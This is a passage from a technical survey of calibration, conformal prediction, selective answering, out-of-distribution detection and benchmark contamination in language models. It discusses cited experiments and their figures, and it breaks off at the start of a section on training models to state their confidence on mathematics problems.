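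The ratio of SQuAD to OOD questions also affects how methods compare. Kamath and colleagues varied it from all SQuAD to all OOD, in both the calibrator's training data and the test set. The calibrator's advantage over softmax confidence was largest on mixed data and almost disappeared when all the questions came from one source, because softmax confidence ranks those fairly well. A result at one ratio can therefore exaggerate or hide a method's value to an operator whose users send a different mix.

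### Conformal prediction

Researchers calculate coverage at 80% accuracy after seeing the test labels. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand. Conformal prediction is a way of doing so with a mathematical guarantee. Its basic version returns a set of possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled questions that the model has not trained on. These form the calibration set.
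2. Give each one the score Sᵢ = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct option).
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

The set then contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage". This report calls it "set coverage" to distinguish it from the share of questions a model answers.

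With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 90. The guarantee assumes that the 99 questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The argument holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be large. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so set coverage can be much lower on one topic.

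A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the new questions are harder, the model tends to give their correct options lower probabilities, and more than 10% of those options will fall below the threshold.

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with a coverage target of 90%, changing only the softmax temperature and the number of bits used to store each model's parameters. When calibration and test used the same settings, average set coverage was 90.2%. When calibration used one of the eleven other settings, average coverage fell to 63.9%, and with the worst setting for each model it fell to 50.8%. A low temperature makes probabilities more extreme, so a correct option that the model ranks second can fall below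 a threshold calibrated on more even probabilities.

The effect was smaller on CommonsenseQA, where the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. Calibrating under every setting and using the largest q brought results back to the target in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger. A study of data shift has to keep these settings fixed, because otherwise the effect of a change in the model could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

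### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the inputs have changed, researchers can give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The weight is the density ratio

r(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the calibration data)

The method then adds up the weights, starting from the lowest score, and sets the threshold q to the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α of the total. The new question also has a weight, r(x), but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite.

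According to *KMM-CP* (2026), this restores the guarantee under two conditions: the distribution of answers for a given input must stay the same, and the calibration data must cover every kind of input in the new data. The first condition rules out concept shift, such as a change in how much detail a correct answer should contain.

Researchers usually estimate r(x) with a classifier that distinguishes calibration inputs from new ones, like the classifiers used to check whether two datasets differ. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, the estimate of r(x) is p(x) / [1 − p(x)], adjusted for the sizes of the two samples.

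The method works worst when the shift is large. If the classifier separates the datasets easily, the calibration questions get tiny weights and the new question gets a large one. Suppose 1,000 calibration questions have a total weight of 40 and the new question has a weight of 10. The infinite score then has 20% of the weight. This exceeds the 10% error allowance, so the set must contain every option. The guarantee still holds, but the set doesn't help the user narrow down the answer.

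Density ratios are also hard to estimate for text because it has so many features. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that a model's embedding of the input, or its sorted output scores, can replace the full text, though either can introduce bias.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, embed each question as 384 numbers, train a classifier on the embeddings and calculate the calibration weights. To limit the new question's weight, they replace it with the largest calibration weight. This avoids the extreme case above and gives one threshold for a whole batch of new questions. Set coverage can still fall below the target. The size of the shortfall depends on how much the scores differ between the two sources, which nobody can measure without labels from the new source.

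The experiments used six-option exam questions from 17 MMLU subjects. Each of 16 open models of the Llama 2 generation was calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The target coverage was 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. The new method raised every model's median set coverage and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it also made the sets somewhat larger.

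Some of this improvement may come from having larger sets rather than from choosing relevant calibration questions. The infinite score always gets some weight. If it gets 5%, the threshold moves from the 90th to about the 95th percentile of the weighted calibration scores. The infinite score's share tends to grow when a few calibration questions hold most of the weight, as happens under a large shift, so the method would add more options there even if its weights were otherwise uninformative. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal sets of the same average size would separate the two effects, but the main baseline was ordinary conformal prediction at the same 90% target.

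### Controlling the error rate among answered questions

A set of options is of little use to a system that must give one answer or none. The system could answer only when the set contains a single option, but the 90% guarantee applies to all questions together, so those single answers could be wrong more than 10% of the time. Methods in several 2026 papers instead control the error rate among the answers a model gives.

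Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, express the goal as a running total. Let S be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains, and let E be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rate among given answers is at most α when

E[S · (E − α)] ≤ 0

where E[…] is the average over questions. With a target of 15%, each right answer lowers the total by 0.15 and each wrong one raises it by 0.85.

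One experiment tested two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Each dataset was split at random into calibration and test questions 100 times. The obvious rule chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on the calibration questions at or below 15%. With this rule, the test error rate exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits, even though there was no distribution shift, because the rule tends to pick a threshold that met the target on the calibration questions by luck. A stricter rule, based on an upper confidence limit for the error rate, exceeded the target in only 1% to 3% of the splits.

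With Lin and Dong's own rule, the model answered 46.2% of the CoQA questions with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of the MedMCQA questions with an average error rate of 13.8%. Coverage was about 7 points higher than with the confidence limit, but the error rate exceeded the target in 13% of the CoQA splits and 8% of the MedMCQA splits. But the rule as printed can't have produced all of these figures. It requires the total to be about −0.85 or lower from the first accepted answer onwards, and one right answer contributes only −0.15. The model would never answer unless at least six answers tied for the highest confidence.

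*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that an earlier rule of this kind can miss its target even without a shift. Its replacement starts from a threshold whose error rate is safely below the target and loosens it by a limited amount. Suppose a threshold accepts half of all questions with an error rate of 4%, and the target is 10%. With 1,000 calibration questions, one version of the method may accept at most 33 more. Even if all 33 were wrong, 53 of about 533 accepted answers would be wrong, or 9.9%. This limit makes the guarantee possible, but it leaves little room for extra answers when the starting error rate is already close to the target.

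### Error targets under a shift

Both of these guarantees require the calibration and test questions to come from the same distribution. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method designed for shifted inputs, using SQuAD for calibration and NewsQA as the shifted data. They required an error rate of at most 10% and answers to at least 60% of the questions. The second requirement matters because a method can meet almost any error target by answering very few questions.

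The method uses reweighted SQuAD questions to estimate the error rate and unlabelled NewsQA questions to estimate the share of questions answered. It accepts a threshold only if the confidence limits for both estimates meet the requirements. It accepted no threshold in any of 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B or 1,000 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The NewsQA labels confirm that refusal was correct. At a 10% error rate, Llama could have answered about 5.0% of the questions and DeepSeek 20.9%. Even at a 20% error rate, DeepSeek could have answered only 52.5%.

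A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of the runs, and the answers that passed the threshold had an average error rate of 27.8%. For DeepSeek, it approved a threshold in only one run, with an error rate of 21.9%.

By itself, the method's refusal to approve a threshold is weak evidence that the target can't be met. In simulations with 1,024 settings, a version that knew the true density ratios approved thresholds in 583 settings, while the version that had to estimate the ratios did so in only 8. Neither approved a threshold that broke the requirements, but the version that estimates the ratios needs far more data and often refuses when a suitable threshold exists.

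In 16 tests, Kotte moved thresholds between datasets without reweighting, using a target error rate of 10%. Four of the tests went from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and the other 12 involved finding names in text. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 tests, and in the other two the model answered almost nothing. On Natural Questions, the models were wrong on 75% to 84% of all questions, so by the formula above they must withhold at least 72% to 82% of their answers to meet the target. Between 39% and 56% of the answers that passed the TriviaQA thresholds were wrong.

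A threshold that adapts to feedback also failed in 14 of the 16 tests, but this result is doubtful because the printed formula lowers the confidence threshold after too many errors, which makes the model answer more. In half of the tests, the model withheld at most 10% of its answers while more than 40% of the answers it gave were wrong. A threshold that rose after errors might do better.

Kotte also tested a monitor that lets the model answer only while the evidence so far supports the error target. The error rate never exceeded the target in the 16 tests, and on easier data the model answered 65% to 97% of the inputs. But the monitor must be given the correct answer to every question, including those the model declined. Kotte proves that if feedback covers only the questions the model answers, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under every possible shift.

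## Testing whether shifted inputs can be detected

An operator can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs before the model answers them. To test a detection method, researchers use it to score every input in an ID test set and an OOD set, then check how well the scores separate the two sets. This test does not measure whether the model's answers are right.

The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random OOD input looks less familiar than a random ID input. On the scale from 0 to 100 used below, 50 is no better than guessing, and a result under 50 means OOD inputs usually look more familiar than ID ones.

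The false alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. It depends heavily on the OOD inputs that are hardest to detect. If 6% of OOD inputs get a confidence above 0.999, the threshold must also be above 0.999, so the detector flags every ID input with a confidence of 0.999 or lower. The false alarm rate can therefore be very high even when AUROC is good.

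Some papers reverse the roles of ID and OOD inputs. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID inputs and count the OOD inputs that it accepts by mistake. They also call this a false alarm rate, but it isn't comparable with the one above.

AUROC and the false alarm rate do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and a detector catches 95 of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about five in six alarms are false.

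### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, where low confidence suggests an OOD input. The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The energy score, log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)], is about 2.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second. A low energy score suggests an OOD input.

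Another approach measures how predictable the text is. Researchers fine-tune a language model on the ID texts, without their labels, and compute the perplexity of each new text of T tokens:

perplexity(x) = exp{−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)}

If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. High perplexity suggests an OOD input. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, T, matters because a text's total likelihood shrinks with every added token. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He used total likelihood to detect OOD texts, with IMDB reviews as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data. AUROC was close to 0, probably because SST-2's single sentences are much shorter than IMDB's paragraphs.

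Distance scores compare the embedding z of a new text with the embeddings of the training texts. The Mahalanobis distance is

d²(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction. A gap of 5 counts for more in a direction where training texts typically vary by 1 than in one where they vary by 10. Simpler versions use the input's cosine similarity to the closest training text, or its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set (KNN).

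### A simulation of both kinds of shift

Arora, Huang and He expected softmax confidence to detect only semantic shift, because the true p(y | x) does not depend on background features such as topic or style. They expected perplexity to detect background shift as well, because a language model estimates p(x), which depends on every feature.

They first tested this idea on artificial data, for which they could calculate both probabilities exactly. In the semantic test, each input had 200 features. Forty were semantic features, which averaged 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The remaining 160 were background features, which averaged 0 in both. The best possible classifier adds up the semantic features and ignores the background.

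To create a semantic shift, the team changed which features carried the class difference. The overlap rate was

r = semantic features shared by ID and OOD data / semantic features in the ID data

An r of 1 therefore means no shift, and a lower r means a larger shift, although the accompanying sentence in the paper says the reverse. The classifier's log-odds for the correct class average 80 on ID data and 80 · r on shifted data, so its confidence falls as the overlap shrinks. Softmax confidence generally detected the shift better than the true density p(x), but both methods were close to chance with full overlap and nearly perfect with none.

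The team created a background shift by adding the same amount to every background feature. The classifier's confidence did not change in response, so its AUROC stayed near chance, while the density score detected the shift better as it grew.

### Fourteen pairs of real datasets

For real text, Arora, Huang and He computed softmax confidence with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and perplexity with a fine-tuned GPT-2, each with between 110 and 120 million parameters. The accuracy column shows RoBERTa's OOD accuracy minus its ID accuracy.

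| ID data | OOD data | Main shift | Softmax AUROC | Perplexity AUROC | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 largest topics | 36 other topics | semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 | no label fits |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | 10 other classes | semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 | no label fits |
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 66.2 | 97.9 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 57.5 | 98.7 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 82.6 | 96.9 | −6.3 |
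| IMDB | Yelp | background | 67.1 | 77.9 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | background | 85.9 | 98.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | background | 61.8 | 86.6 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 78.7 | 94.6 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 75.6 | 96.7 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 45.1 | 81.2 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | background | 55.5 | 81.4 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | background | 56.1 | 75.7 | −4.4 |
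| MNLI | RTE | background | 76.5 | 68.0 | −8.3 |

Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than perplexity on both semantic pairs, while perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, and the two measures disagree on one of them. On DBPedia, which sorts Wikipedia articles by subject, perplexity had the lower false alarm rate, though at 78.3% it was still too high for most uses.

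Two controlled tests support the general pattern. The first appended unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia for the ID data and online comments for the OOD data. Perplexity detected the OOD data better as the added text grew longer. The second test moved more news topics from the ID to the OOD side, which improved detection with softmax confidence. The pattern also depends on the model. A RoBERTa with 355 million parameters detected the shift from IMDB to Yelp much better than the smaller RoBERTa, but did no better on unseen news topics.

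A simple word-based classifier trained on examples from both sides of each pair scored at least 96.7 on every background pair. The texts are therefore easy to tell apart when a detector is trained on both kinds, although softmax confidence missed differences between them.

### Challenge sets that defeat both scores

Eight more pairs use examples that people or programs designed to expose a model's weaknesses. The ID data are IMDB for the edited reviews and MNLI for the rest.

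| OOD data | Change | Softmax AUROC | Perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDB reviews | small edits reverse the sentiment | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| HANS | template sentences with many shared words | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| Length mismatch | adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 51.6 | 19.6 |
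| Spelling errors | misspells a word in the premise | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| Antonyms | an antonym makes the sentences contradict | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | requires reasoning about quantities | 75.8 | 27.5 |

In more than 95% of comparisons, the ID text had higher perplexity than the antonym example. The premise and hypothesis are nearly identical in the antonym examples, and repeated words are easy for a language model to predict. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 95.5 on these examples but lower it to 1.7 on HANS, and an operator can't know in advance which kind of input will arrive. Arora, Huang and He point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

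Softmax confidence fails for a different reason: many of these examples keep a shortcut, such as shared words, that makes the classifier confidently wrong.

### The conflict between detection and calibration

RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp. A calibrated model should therefore be about as confident on Yelp as on SST-2, and its softmax AUROC should be near 50. The measured AUROC of 57.5 counts as poor detection, although it is close to what a well-calibrated model would score.

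Suppose a method gave every SST-2 sentence a confidence of 0.94 and every Yelp review 0.70. Its detection AUROC would be a perfect 100, but its expected calibration error on Yelp would be 24 percentage points. A selective system using these confidence scores would withhold thousands of correct answers.

The same tension appears in the 12 background pairs. Softmax AUROC averaged 53 where accuracy rose, 63 where accuracy fell by up to 5 points and 80 where it fell by more. The averages for perplexity were 87, 85 and 91, so it detected a change of source almost regardless of whether accuracy fell. Between genres of MNLI, softmax AUROC was sometimes below 50. For example, a model trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* was rightly more confident on government documents, where its accuracy was 87.8% against 82.5% on *Slate*, so its AUROC was 45.3.

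When inputs come from unseen classes, low confidence usually improves both calibration and detection. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines detection as assigning each input to one of the K known classes or to one extra class for everything new, with as few errors as possible. Under this definition, flagging a Yelp review that the model could have labelled correctly is an error.

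Even then, softmax confidence is an indirect measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits, not whether any does. A classifier is uncertain about a review that mixes praise and complaints, even though the review is ID. It can also confidently mislabel an input from a new class if the input has the features that separate the known classes. Distance scores can fail as well, because training doesn't encourage a classifier to learn features that its labels don't require. In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis distance scored only 53.7 at detecting the dogs. The experiments use images, and this may be less of a problem for text detectors because a pretrained language model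 starts with far more knowledge than its labels require.

Detecting background shift is still sometimes the right goal. Without labels for a new source, an operator can't tell whether accuracy has held up, and detecting the shift shows where to collect them. Baran and colleagues describe a document-processing system that sends unfamiliar texts to a person for review. Arora, Huang and He favour caution in health care, where a chatbot may be asked about a new variant of a disease and a wrong answer could be harmful. When labels show that the model performs well despite the shift, they suggest improving its accuracy across domains instead. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, a model that flags every unfamiliar legal question may avoid false confidence without being useful.

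### Tests at several distances

Baran and colleagues used HuffPost headlines as ID data and compared eight scores on their near-OOD, far-OOD and distinct groups, averaging the results over five training runs of RoBERTa. The table shows AUROC for three of the scores.

| OOD data | Group | Softmax | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other HuffPost topics | near | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Tweets | near | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
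| SST-2 | far | 84.2 | 92.6 | 96.4 |
| Yelp | far | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| IMDB | far | 96.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Other languages | distinct | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Shuffled words from the ID topics | separate test | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 |

Detection generally becomes easier with distance from the training data, as it did for the out-of-scope requests in NaLUE. But the team assigned the groups by human judgement, and the texts differ in length as well as subject. The headlines and SST-2 texts both average 10 words, while Yelp reviews average 133 and IMDB reviews 231. SST-2 may be the hardest far-OOD set partly because length is less useful for distinguishing its texts from the headlines.

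The shuffled headlines show a weakness that varying only the subject would miss. Each one consists of words drawn at random from all the headlines in a topic, so no reader would mistake it for a real headline. KNN still scored only 67.6 on them, which suggests that the classifier relied mostly on which words appeared and little on their order.

Results for the same pair can also differ greatly between papers. Baran and colleagues measured a softmax AUROC of 75.7 from SST-2 to Yelp, 18 points higher than Arora, Huang and He found with the same size of RoBERTa. Baran and colleagues' scores varied by only about 2 points between training runs, but they trained for longer and used a different selection of SST-2 texts, and either difference could explain the gap. Researchers should therefore compare a new method with a baseline from the same training run, not with a number from another paper.

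*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) introduced MILTOOD-C, which covers about 180 dataset pairs in English, French, German and Spanish. The benchmark varies the number of classes, from 2 to 150, rather than the distance between ID and OOD texts. Most earlier work took embeddings from a model's last layer, but that layer was rarely the best one. The paper's method computes a distance at every layer and checks whether the series of distances is unusual compared with those of the training texts. Its best version averaged an AUROC of 99, compared with 92 for cosine similarity at the last layer and 83 for softmax confidence. But the ID and OOD texts in each pair come from different datasets, so the average is weak evidence of how well the method detects new classes within one dataset.

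*OpenAutoNLU* tests only three of its four levels of distance: intents held out from the same dataset, requests from another dataset, and gibberish. It combines them in equal parts and reports one F1 score for detecting OOD inputs. Without OOD examples in training, the scores were 0.43 on Banking77, 0.38 on HWU64, 0.52 on MASSIVE and 0.76 on SNIPS. Readers can't tell from a combined score whether the detector missed the held-out intents or the gibberish, although the purpose of grading distance is to separate such cases.

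Those F1 scores are also low partly because OOD inputs are rare in the tests. Each test has about as many OOD inputs as inputs from one of the larger ID classes. With 1,200 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs, a detector that caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 3% of the ID inputs would have an F1 of 0.53.

### Embeddings from large models

Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA, a family of open models from 2023, using the embedding of each text's last token. Their far-OOD test pairs SST-2 with datasets for other tasks, such as classifying questions. Their near-OOD tests use requests about banking or travel. In each domain, half the intents are ID and the other half are OOD.

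| Model and score | Far-OOD AUROC | Banking AUROC | Travel AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, softmax | 90.5 | 72.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, cosine | 99.0 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-65B, cosine | 99.0 | 95.6 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, softmax | 94.7 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, cosine | 99.3 | 96.4 | 97.8 |

The far-OOD test is too easy to show the benefit of a larger model. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, even RoBERTa-large scored 99.8 without fine-tuning. The test also uses inputs meant for other tasks, which Arora, Huang and He exclude as unrealistic. The near-OOD tests are more informative. On banking requests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 79.3 with cosine similarity, 17 points below the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

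Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to the shape of its embedding space. The average cosine similarity between two banking requests was 0.55 in LLaMA-7B but 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, which leaves little room to distinguish them. Some near-OOD requests were hard for LLaMA too. For example, it mistook "what is the balance on my bills" for a question about a bank balance.

### Likelihood ratios

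A fine-tuned model and the base model it came from can together act as a detector. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the ratio

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like the ID data, so a high ratio of the pretrained model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's suggests an OOD input. Length affects both likelihoods, so much of its influence cancels out in the ratio. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and the much shorter SST-2 sentences as OOD data, the raw likelihood from Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the ratio had an AUROC of 100.

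On three near-OOD sets of user requests, the ratio improved AUROC from 96.0 to 99.4 on ROSTD, from 91.2 to 99.3 on SNIPS and from 82.1 to 91.7 on CLINC150. The ratio does not use the ID labels. A Mahalanobis method that does use them scored higher on CLINC150, at 98.2, probably because the labels of 150 intents describe the ID data in much more detail.

The ratio assumes that OOD inputs are ordinary language, which the base model can predict. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and on one collection of such messages the ratio scored 86.6, while the raw likelihood scored 96.0. On Enron's emails, the ratio did far better than the raw likelihood, scoring 99.1 compared with 72.1.

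OOD questions are harder to detect because they are short, so Zhang and colleagues also computed the ratio for the fine-tuned model's answer. MetaMath, a mathematics model, replied with a pointless calculation when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. The table compares three versions of the ratio for MetaMath, with mathematics problems as ID data, and for a legal model, with questions about court cases as ID data. The OOD questions come from SQuAD 2.0.

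| Text used for the ratio | MetaMath AUROC | Legal model AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 21.4 | 24.6 |
| Answer alone | 63.8 | 90.8 |
| Answer, given the question | 73.9 | 39.2 |

The version that works best for MetaMath does worse than guessing for the legal model. Using the answer alone is the safest of the three, but a score of 63.8 is still weak. An operator would have to test the versions on some known OOD questions before relying on one.

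### Detection from individual tokens

Most distance scores average a text's token embeddings, which can hide what is unusual about it. Suppose every ID text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every OOD text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text then average to (0, 0). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) instead learns several sets of weights that emphasise different tokens, and compares each weighted average with its counterpart for the training data. With equal weights and enough sets, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

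They tested it on a model that summarises BBC news, with articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD data. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the share of OOD inputs that passed as ID fell from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%. On the hardest set, news from CNN and the Daily Mail, AUROC rose from 75.8 to 97.5. Detection is useful here because summarising models have responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

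The method helped much less with English–French translation, where the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ID fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. Hofmann and colleagues did not test classification or extractive question answering, so the large gain on news summaries may not carry over to those tasks.

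## Testing large language models whose training data is unknown

A public test set may already be part of a large language model's training data. Górski and colleagues searched Baszta's training data and found that it included nearly all of PL-Guard. Most developers of large models don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't run such a search. If they call a test set OOD, they also have to say which data it differs from.

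### What the test set differs from

There are three bodies of data to compare a test set with, and each affects the results in its own way:

- The pretraining data supply most of what the model knows. A model may fail on a text from a rare source because it has hardly seen anything like it.
- The post-training data, which include fine-tuning examples and the tasks used for reinforcement learning, affect how the model answers. They can make it more willing to guess or more certain in tone.
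- The data used to fit the confidence method determine how a score becomes a probability. A temperature fitted on one dataset may be wrong for another even if the model knows both subjects equally well.

Researchers usually know what data they used to fit the confidence method, but not what data the model was trained on. Suppose they fit a confidence method for Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, on TriviaQA and test it on questions that people typed into Google. The test questions are OOD for the confidence method but may be ID for the model, since both datasets have been public for years.

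### How test questions reach a model

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways a benchmark can contaminate a model's training data. Web crawlers can copy the benchmark's own files into the pretraining data, or copy blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its questions. Fine-tuning datasets may contain questions much like the benchmark's. Some developers also add test questions on purpose to raise their models' scores.

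A search for exact copies misses reworded questions. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 contain many "semantic duplicates" of questions from major reasoning benchmarks. A semantic duplicate rewords a benchmark question, poses a broader task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it. Training on duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions can also raise accuracy on its other questions, but accuracy on related benchmarks mostly stays the same.

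However, finding a copy of the test data does not prove that a score is too high. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes cases in which a model trained on test data but did no better on it.

### New and private questions

One remedy, which Yuan and colleagues recommend, is to test the model on questions written after its training cutoff. The benchmark then needs regular updates, and each update can change its difficulty, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

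Another remedy is to keep the test set private so that web crawlers can't copy it, but then outside researchers can't check its labels or measure how it differs from other data. Testing a closed model through its developer's service also sends the questions to that developer. If part of the benchmark is public, training on those questions or rewordings of them can raise accuracy on the private part.

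Neither remedy ensures a distribution shift. A newly written arithmetic problem is free of contamination but hardly OOD for a model that has trained on thousands of similar ones. New problems similar to old ones can still help detect contamination. Cheng and colleagues describe GSM1k, a set of new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K's school mathematics problems in style, difficulty and human solve rate. If a model does much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, contamination is a more likely cause than shift.

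### A contamination test step by step

With full access to the training data, researchers can search for shared word sequences or similar embeddings. Other tests need only the model's token probabilities. One of these is CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, built on the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict other texts from it. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example teaches it little and can disrupt its recall of memorised text. The test works as follows:

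1. Take a text x from the dataset and compute the average log-probability that the model gives its tokens.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of x and compute the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for every text. The contamination score is the percentage of texts with Δ(x) below 0.

For example, if the average rises from −2.0 to −1.8, Δ is 0.2 and the text does not count towards the score. If Δ is negative for 850 of 1,000 texts, the score is 85%.

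Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models whose training data are public. Nearly all the datasets that a model had trained on scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. Scores between 60% and 80% are ambiguous. The AUROC for separating seen from unseen datasets was 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three earlier methods.

The seen datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and arXiv, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so the two groups also differed in type. To address this objection, the team ran a second experiment in which they fine-tuned four models on datasets the models had not seen. The scores on those datasets rose above 90%.

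The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. This fits its developers' account that they trained on the training questions and removed close matches to the test questions. But the base models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored only 68%, 70% and 45% on the same training questions. By the usual thresholds, the largest model's score doesn't indicate that it was trained on these questions, although its developers say they used them. Zawalski and colleagues argue that larger models rely less on memorisation. If so, a large model's low score is weak evidence that a test set was absent from its training data.

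High scores can also be misleading, because contamination isn't their only cause. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scores above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its chat training makes it tend to end any text and start a conversation. Amazon reviews published after a model's training data was collected scored up to about 60%, probably because similar reviews are common on the web. Comparing several models on the same dataset helps distinguish these effects from contamination.

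Small test sets also make scores less precise. Sampling error makes a score near 50% uncertain by about 10 percentage points on 100 texts, and by about 18 on the 30 problems in one year of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The test responds to similar data as well as exact copies. After a model was trained on some MMLU questions, its score was also high on other MMLU questions. This is a weakness for proving that a developer used a particular file, but an advantage for studying distribution shift, where unseen questions from a familiar source should count as familiar.

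All tests of this kind are also less reliable on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that signs of contamination fade after reinforcement learning.

### Training confidence on mathematics

Recent studies avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring shift relative to the data used to fit the confidence method. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence both before reasoning and after answering. The training data were BigMathDigits, a set of 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

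The two confidences have different targets. Before it reasons, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, so the target is the share of its sampled attempts that are right. After it answers, the target is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In both cases, the reward is

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − target)²

The model also earns a reward for a correct answer, because otherwise it could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

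The team chose the checkpoint that did best on mathematics problems and tested it unchanged on TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. The table shows ECE, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the confidence the model states after answering. The rival methods each train only one confidence estimate, and the best of them differs from row to row.

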